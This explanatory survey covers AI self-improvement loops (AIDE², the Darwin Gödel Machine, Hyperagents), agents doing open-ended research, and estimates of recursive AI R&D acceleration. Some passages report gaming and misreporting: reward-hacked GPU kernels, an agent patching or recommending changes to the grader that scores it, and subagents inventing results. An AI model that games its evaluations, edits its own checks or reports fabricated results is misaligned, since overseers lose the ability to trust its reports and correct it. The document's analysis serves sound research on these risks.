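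The self-written articles answered the question more directly. But even among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own 38 per cent of the time and the others 13 per cent. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own work, but could not tell whether the content or the style was responsible.

The set of documents the model reads has narrowed, but its weights have not changed because no training takes place. If someone removed the articles it wrote, its answers would be as varied as before. The damage is therefore easier to undo than model collapse, provided that the original sources still exist and someone can tell them apart from the later ones.

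Prevention may be harder, though. When a model trains on accumulated data, keeping the original examples in the pool limits the loss of variety. The Search design also kept the original pages in the pool, but 75 per cent of the simulations still ended in collapse. The prompt had room for only ten passages, the search returned the model's own passages more often than chance would predict, and the model then cited them disproportionately.

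The simulations left out some things that would slow collapse, such as new outside pages and instructions to include a range of views. Collapse here means that the answers became alike, not that they became wrong. But when the question was about the best streamers, different names survived in repeated runs, so the final consensus was partly an accident.

A research agent's records could work the same way. Suppose an agent tests a method once with a bad setting, writes that the method doesn't work, and later reads this note when choosing its next experiment. It probably won't test the method again, and each new report that repeats the claim makes the evidence look stronger. Druck and Smith did not test research notes, and an agent can rerun the experiment, a safeguard their simulations lacked. Raw measurements in the archive would also help, but only if the agent reads them and not just its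 summary.

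## Can a research agent improve itself repeatedly?

Research agents are good at rewriting and testing code, and their own harnesses are code. Srikanth and colleagues used this in AIDE², where one agent repeatedly rewrites another's harness. The weights of the agents' models stay fixed. The researchers all work at Weco AI, which sells research agents, and they compare their results with those of the company's own production agent.

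### Two loops

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measurable goal. For example, it might receive a training script and try to improve the accuracy of the model the script produces. The agent edits the code, runs it, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed budget for the language model and computing. It then chooses one solution to submit, and a program scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over a fixed set of tasks.

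In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. If the new version earns a higher grade, the next rewrite starts from it. Otherwise, the next rewrite starts from the old version. This acceptance rule never changes during a run.

The fixed budget prevents a version from winning by spending more, and the private scores make it harder to win by fitting the public ones. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public scores, so a loop without private scores would probably have accepted many of them. However, the outer loop selects versions by their private scores, so those scores are not a held-out test of the whole loop, and part of any rise in the grade may be luck.

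The tasks came from machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimisation puzzles and the design of agent harnesses. Every inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The first inner agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE, an earlier agent for machine-learning engineering. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years.

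In the main run, the agent that wrote the changes stayed the same while a different agent improved. The process was recursive only in the sense that each accepted version of the second agent was the starting point for the next.

### Seven improvements in eight days

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, of which the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that Weco's production agent scored on the same tasks. The accepted rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements continued but did not speed up. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

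Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains realistic research code. These three resemble the selection tasks but do not overlap with them. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the run. The table gives mean scores with one standard error, and higher is better.

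| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Midpoint agent (rewrite 47) | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Final agent (rewrite 85) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

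The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the selection tasks. The comparison with the production agent is less impressive than it looks. The two scored about the same on FML-Bench, and the production agent was a weak baseline on ALE-Bench, where it did no better than the stripped-down starting agent.

The large gain in weather forecasting comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The midpoint and final agents found the same kind of numerical change in every run, while the starting and production agents each found a comparable solution at most once. Rewriting the harness seems to have made the agent more reliable at finding a good solution that was already possible.

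Most of the gain came in the first half of the run. The midpoint agent scored slightly higher than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 and slightly lower on FML-Bench, but all three differences were within the margin of error. The last two accepted rewrites brought a clear improvement only on ALE-Bench.

### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried could descend from one early draft, and it could settle too early on one kind of idea. The final agent addresses this by sorting its solutions by five strategies, including "conservative", "aggressive rewrite" and "ensemble". At 70 per cent of steps, it chooses a strategy by its past results, with a bonus for strategies it has tried less often, and extends the best solution of that kind. At the other 30 per cent, it chooses at random, favouring strategies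 with high scores. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution overall and continues it under a different strategy.

The prompts also became much shorter, because the starting agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt, while the final agent uses a brief summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. On a fixed budget, this can allow more attempts. When at least 15 per cent of its attempts have bugs, the final agent also adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating the mistakes.

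These are sensible repairs, but they fix weaknesses that a simple agent had from the start. For example, five of the starting agent's runs on FML-Bench ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window. The rejected proposals were also largely standard search methods. One had a language model choose between solutions in pairwise tournaments, and its grade was 0.090 below the best agent's at the time.

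Not all the accepted code was useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed the agent's choice. They cannot yet tell which of the other parts matter.

The final agent's code also includes a patch for a flaw in the evaluation. In one task, the private scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But such a patch could raise an agent's grade without making it better at research. The gains on the four outside benchmarks are more convincing because they don't depend on that script.

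### Less reward hacking

An outer loop that selects for high grades might favour agents that inflate their scores. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this by having agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's basic calculations. The run had not included this kind of task. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into training runs for three types of network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up or crashed in training.

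The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 39 per cent for the midpoint agent and 32 per cent for the final one. The production agent's rate was also 39 per cent. These rates are based on only 38 combinations of kernel and network. The starting agent had 21 cases and the final agent had 12, just three fewer than the production agent.

This measure doesn't distinguish cheating from honest failure, since a kernel can work well in isolation and badly in a larger program for ordinary technical reasons. It also leaves out kernels that were no faster in isolation, so an agent could lower its rate by being worse at the task.

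The cause of the fall in reward hacking is unknown. It may be a reminder, added to every coding prompt, that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. If so, deleting the reminder might increase reward hacking again. The grade never measured reward hacking directly, but it favoured agents whose solutions still performed well on private data, so some decrease is not very surprising.

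### The ignition test

For gains to compound as Good imagined, each improved agent must also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call the ignition test, in which the midpoint agent ran the outer loop for three new runs and Weco's production agent ran it for three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started by rewriting the same midpoint agent, so the two groups differed only in which agent wrote the changes.

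The runs led by the midpoint agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the production agent at 0.782, so there was no obvious loss of quality with the midpoint agent. Its average reached its final level after roughly 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. The midpoint agent may have been the faster improver, but the results varied too much between runs for Srikanth and colleagues to conclude this. The test therefore did not show that improving an agent makes it a better improver.

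The tie may partly reflect a ceiling on grades. The main run and both groups in the ignition test ended between 0.778 and 0.782. If that is close to the best grade any harness could get on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and the same budget, a better improver could have reached that grade sooner but could not have scored much higher.

The test also had no runs led by the original stripped-down agent. Such runs could have shown whether the rewriting had made the agent a better improver than it was at the start, even if it was no better than Weco's product. Srikanth and colleagues say the additional runs needed for a firm answer would be prohibitively expensive.

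### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same agent solved the tasks and wrote the changes to its own code. The first was a simple coding agent with a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own benchmark results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

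The system used two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench contains problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table gives the percentage of problems each version's best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
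| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| System always modifies the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving and gained 30 points. More of its new agents could still edit code (51 per cent, compared with 33 per cent). This suggests that the agents became better at making improvements, although the starting agent had only two tools and was easy to beat.

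The Polyglot scores came from the 50 problems that the system had used for selection. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of those problems, but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

The system relies on better coders also being better at rewriting themselves. This is plausible because rewriting an agent is a coding task, but a high-scoring agent can still produce weak modified versions. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the problems but its modified versions solve only 45 per cent, while another solves 40 per cent and its modified versions solve 55 per cent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system by Wang and colleagues, with addressing this problem. In that system, agents are judged by the performance of all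 their descendants, so the second agent would be more likely to be chosen for further modification. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), this measure is called clade-level metaproductivity after Huxley's notion of a clade, a group made up of an ancestor and its descendants.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed, hand-written procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this procedure part of the code the agent can rewrite. When the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, its median score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 in 100 iterations. The initial score was zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The original system reached 0.590 after people adapted it to the task, and the difference between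 the two systems was not statistically significant.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the improvers separately. They froze each improver and had it create 50 new agents for a task it had not seen before, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They then measured how far the best of these agents outscored the starting agent. The original improver's median gain was zero. Improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics achieved large gains, and a further test indicated that nearly all of the benefit came from the improvers rather than from the task-solving code that came with them.

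This is stronger evidence that an improver can itself improve than the ignition test provided, but the baseline to beat was much weaker. The original improver did almost as badly as possible, and the first problem to overcome was again the answer format. Srikanth and colleagues compared their agent with one that people had spent two years developing. An agent might well pass the easier test and then stop getting better as an improver. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

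### When the weights change

Each trial in A-Evolve-Training, Amazon's post-training campaign, produced new weights, which makes experiments far more expensive. The campaign tested 28 variations over several weeks, while AIDE² tested 99 rewrites in eight days. Shi and colleagues estimate that one trial costs about 1,000 times as much as in typical research with very small models, though they call this figure illustrative. Repeating a run to check whether a gain is real is therefore expensive too.

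The agents did find at least one unexpected improvement. According to A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the project's own website, the agents increased one type of puzzle from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent of the training data. The researchers would have expected this to hurt performance on other types, but performance on them improved. The same system has since post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. A-EVO Lab treats this only as evidence that the process runs at that scale, because there are no human results for comparison.

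The four systems differ in what they change and in how progress develops:

| System | What changes | What decides | Length | Did gains flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Harness of a research agent | Private scores on research tasks | 99 rewrites in the main run | Yes, after the midpoint on three of four outside benchmarks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness of a coding agent, which writes its own changes | Coding benchmarks | 80 iterations | Not clearly, but quickly if the starting agent wrote all the changes |
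| Hyperagents | Harness and the procedure for improving it | Coding tests, past paper decisions and robot simulations | 80 or 100 iterations | Scores kept rising, but no acceleration shown |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training recipe, and weights within each round | Public leaderboard, with an internal score as a guide | 4 rounds | Gains fell from 0.02 to 0.01 per round, close to the best human score |

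A harness mainly helps a model make better use of the ability it has. If a model finds a good solution in 1 per cent of its attempts, it has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts. If a better harness makes attempts efficient enough to run 100, the chance rises to 63 per cent. Training that raised the success rate per attempt to 5 per cent would have about the same effect with only 20 attempts. But if the model never produces a good solution, more attempts don't help. The harness would have to supply missing information or split the task into easier steps, or the weights would have to change.

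Harness improvements can carry over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE²'s final harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 with the starting harness. However, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5 on MLE-Bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results were also uneven. Its best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but its best Polyglot agent improved the scores of two Claude models by only about one point. A harness that corrects one model's weaknesses may be of little use to a model that doesn't have them.

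Changes to the weights can have broader side effects. Zhou and colleagues note in their work on Athanor that one training recipe may raise some abilities while lowering others, so a single average score can hide a loss.

AIDE², the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents could stall or accept a bad rewrite, but they could not undergo model collapse or policy collapse, because their models were frozen. In A-Evolve-Training, each round started from the same base model, so any damage to the weights did not carry over to the next round. The successes of these four systems are therefore not evidence that a loop would stay stable if each model trained its successor.

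Some newer systems change both the harness and the weights. *SIA-W* improves the harness first, then trains the model on feedback from the task. It reports gains over harness changes alone on all three of its tasks, including 16 percentage points in classifying criminal charges. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that writes the harness changes. It runs the edited harnesses on coding tasks and uses the results, both successes and failures, as training data. It reports better results than earlier methods on three coding benchmarks. The model's errors can enter its own weights through this training, but the results of running the code still provide an outside check.

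## How much AI research can agents do, and is progress feeding on itself?

AIDE² and the other self-rewriting systems worked on tasks that a program could score. In open-ended research, an agent also has to pick a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed. An agent that can't do these things can take over only part of the work of building its successor, however well it writes code.

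### Research without a score

Open-ended research is hard to test. Benchmarks mostly leave it out because they need a numerical score. Some developers have submitted papers written by agents to conferences, but they don't have to disclose the rejections, and reviewers often disagree. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggested that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

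In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not find the answer online or remember it from training. The graders had spent months on the same question.

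The two papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in prepaid API credit, GPU time and full web access. It could start subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

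The authors graded the two papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, but the engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

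Both agents stopped exploring early when their first experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a general conclusion.

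Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient towards the early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

This looks like a generation–verification gap for research, since the AI reviewers identified weaknesses that the agents could not fix. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could exploit such a gap. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these two papers. The AI reviewers were also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

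Both agents finished with less than half of their API credit spent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best candidate or writing the paper. It found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but again made no novel contribution.

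The researchers found no cheating by the agents. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. In five cases a subagent misrepresented or invented a result, and each time the main agent noticed.

One smaller trial bears directly on self-improvement. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to rewrite the harness so that the failures would not recur. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the underlying problems. AIDE² could use a grade to test each rewrite and discard the bad ones, but Fable 5 had to judge for itself what would help.

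Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an agent had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so reporting a negative result may have looked better than admitting failure. Some members of the core team disclose that they are well-known sceptics about runaway self-improvement. The team could not test Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research, and companies have released stronger models since. The agents' logs are probably more informative than the grades, because the same reluctance to start over appeared with both models.

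### Research with a score

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had an agent look for the best mixture of training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The baseline was the best mixture its researchers had found using more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Limited to 11,000 GPU-hours, the agent trained 19 models and raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8 to 62.8 per cent.

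Each training run took about 38 hours. When one finished, a timer started a new agent session, which read the project's files, interpreted the result, chose the next recipe and left a note for the next session. The sessions kept their interpretations in a logbook and the raw scores in a separate file, so a later session could check an earlier conclusion against the scores. The researchers had frozen the training and scoring code, and the loop would halt if that code changed.

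For three days, the agent was puzzled by poor results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. It tried to fix them with new training data before it thought to read the grading code. The grader accepted "B" with an explanation on the same line but rejected it if the explanation came after a blank line. The researchers then graded all the runs again. For experiment 5, the best run by their own measure, the comparison was reversed:

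| ScienceQA grading | Baseline | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Corrected grader | 76.0% | 77.6% |

Hugging Face reports that this run beat the baseline on all ten benchmarks, but this is true only with the corrected grader. The correction was justified because the old grader marked right answers wrong. But it also raised the agent's score by changing the evaluator, which a self-improvement loop should not be able to do unsupervised. In this case, the agent could only recommend the correction, and people applied it to the baseline as well.

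The agent and the researchers disagreed about which run was best. The researchers had left the agent to devise its own overall score, and it changed the formula several times. Its final version averaged the last three saved copies of each model and picked run 11, while the researchers used a single copy and picked run 5. The agent had good reason to average, because on several benchmarks scores varied as much between saved copies of one model as between different recipes. Both methods chose the winner on the same benchmarks that had guided the search, so the four-point gain is probably somewhat too high.

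Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision, a problem from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. A weak model provides the training labels for a stronger one, and the goal is for the strong model to perform as if it had learned from true answers. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 after training on true answers, a strong model that scores 65 after training on the weak labels has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

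Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents recovered 0.97 within five days. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, or a hundred eight-hour days. But those hours cost only about $18,000, and paying for many attempts makes sense when the good ones can be identified with a test. Anthropic notes that the outcomes of most alignment research can't be graded this way.

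A scored task can also reveal that a better method exists, which a researcher with an open question usually doesn't know. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, agents try to reduce the number of training steps that a small language model needs to reach a set level of error. They start from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and know that it can be beaten because the latest claimed record is 2,600. The agent that gave up on its detector might have searched longer if it had known that there was something to find.

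### What the companies measure

Real research at an AI company mixes both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves.

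OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents' estimated success rate when working on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but the rates are still low for long unsupervised projects. If failures are independent and nobody steps in, an agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time will complete three such tasks in a row only about 10 per cent of the time.

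The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own examples with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
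| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The low figure for building environments matters most for a self-improving loop, because environments supply the tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning. If agents can't build them reliably, people still have to provide much of the outside check.

OpenAI acknowledges that these rates depend partly on what researchers choose to delegate. The figures understate progress if staff hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if staff have learned which jobs suit an agent. A completed task can also contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

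OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. iXBT reports that those working on post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some who work on pretraining had developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought their own judgment of which ideas deserved attention was still better than the agent's, but doubted that this would last.

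Anthropic instead measures the share of research work that its Claude models lead. In September it put this share at 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by Claude models. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work but completed none of it autonomously. Humans therefore still supervise the work that Claude leads.

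In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

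Part of this gap arises because benchmark times are usually those of a capable programmer, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate also makes the numbers look small. OpenAI's 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours suggests that its agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two hours. That can be very useful to a researcher who checks the work, but an unsupervised loop needs something closer to Naam's standard, or a test that is easy to run and catches the failures.

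### Has progress sped up?

Heavy use of agents doesn't show that research is moving faster. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it also had far more computing power than in 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explained in July that working out how much progress is due to AI also requires estimating the contributions of human research and training compute. The evidence also comes late, because the gains only become visible once a new model has them.

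METR then tried to make such an estimate for Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October, studied data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central result, a rate 1.9 times as high since October 2025 as in the period before. Other ways of looking at it give different answers:

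| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the employees' estimates as very weak evidence. The estimates came from informal polls, and a speed-up for one person does not mean an equal speed-up for the company. For example, if AI made just over half of all research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be only 1.9 times as fast.

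METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less confident in its estimate that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that estimate is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the rate.

The doubling is open to dispute. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025,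 only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024, and the two figures cover different periods and models.

Infobae also lists METR's own doubts. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Agents help most with these tasks, so a company could double its progress on the index while gaining much less in the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

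Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic also had the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

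Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. Zvi notes that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's higher figure includes newer unreleased models. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

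### How strong is the feedback?

Even a real doubling could level off. Whether progress feeds on itself depends on how much further progress each improvement causes. Suppose that one unit of progress, such as a better training method, improves later research enough to produce another r units that would not have happened otherwise. Those r units produce r² more, and so on. For r below 1, the total is

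1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| r | Total progress from one initial unit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

At r = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 each round adds more. Small errors in estimating r matter little when the feedback is weak, but they matter much more as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the total only from 1.25 to 1.33, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

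Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts r in the series between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback would then add 11 to 25 per cent to the progress that people and computing power produce, a useful gain but far from an explosion.

METR's later figures can't be converted directly into a value for r, because a speed-up measures how much AI helps now, whereas r measures how much more it would help after a further improvement. If AI alone raises the rate from 1 to about 1.7, setting 1/(1 − r) equal to 1.7 gives an r of about 0.4, which would wrongly imply a much stronger loop. For example, a laboratory that adopts a tool which permanently doubles its pace but never improves has a speed-up of 2 and no feedback. In a second laboratory, each new model raises the pace of research by 10 per cent, including the work on the next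 model. This laboratory overtakes the first one's pace only after eight models, but its pace keeps growing.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this distinction precise. He defines a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is the gain in research productivity that a small increase in AI capability would bring if nothing got in the way, χ is the share of that gain that remains after the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. More money or computing power can speed up the whole process without changing R, because in the basic model it scales the gains and the rising difficulty equally.

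The survival share, χ, connects this theory to self-training collapse. If a is 3 and σ is 2, a loop that keeps every gain has R = 1.5. If 40 per cent of the gain disappears because results fail their tests, reviewers can't keep up, or improvements never reach the next model, R falls to 0.9 and the loop no longer amplifies gains. A company that mistakes a higher internal score for a real improvement would overestimate χ and therefore the strength of the loop. χ can be high without full autonomy, as long as the people in the process don't lose much of the gain.

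R can also fall as research advances. In Burtsev's reference model, capability x starts at 0 and can approach 1, the limit of the current research paradigm, and the difficulty term is σ = 2/(1 − x). If the surviving gain χa stays at 3, the result is:

| Capability x | Difficulty σ | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 |

This loop amplifies improvements for the first third of the way and dampens them after that. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another period of amplification. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how far along today's methods are. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

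An amplifying loop is also limited in speed, because an improvement has to reach the next model before it can help with research again. Even with unlimited research throughput, an improvement can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, this is a factor of 2.25 a year. When R is just above 1, the amplification is so slow that it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary progress.

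Burtsev's model also implies that one company's R may not be enough to show whether progress is sustaining itself. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains 0.4 from the other laboratory's, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute reach a closely related threshold, according to Burtsev. They work with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. They also distinguish a speed-up across all research abilities from a speed-up in only narrow ones, and Kirgis and colleagues cite this distinction as a reason to test open-ended research.

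The distinction matters because the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, make this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They refer to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1/(1 − p + p/s)

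times as fast. Making half of the work 100 times as fast therefore only doubles the overall speed. At 90 per cent of the work, the result is about nine times. Further gains then depend almost entirely on the work that AI has not yet sped up.

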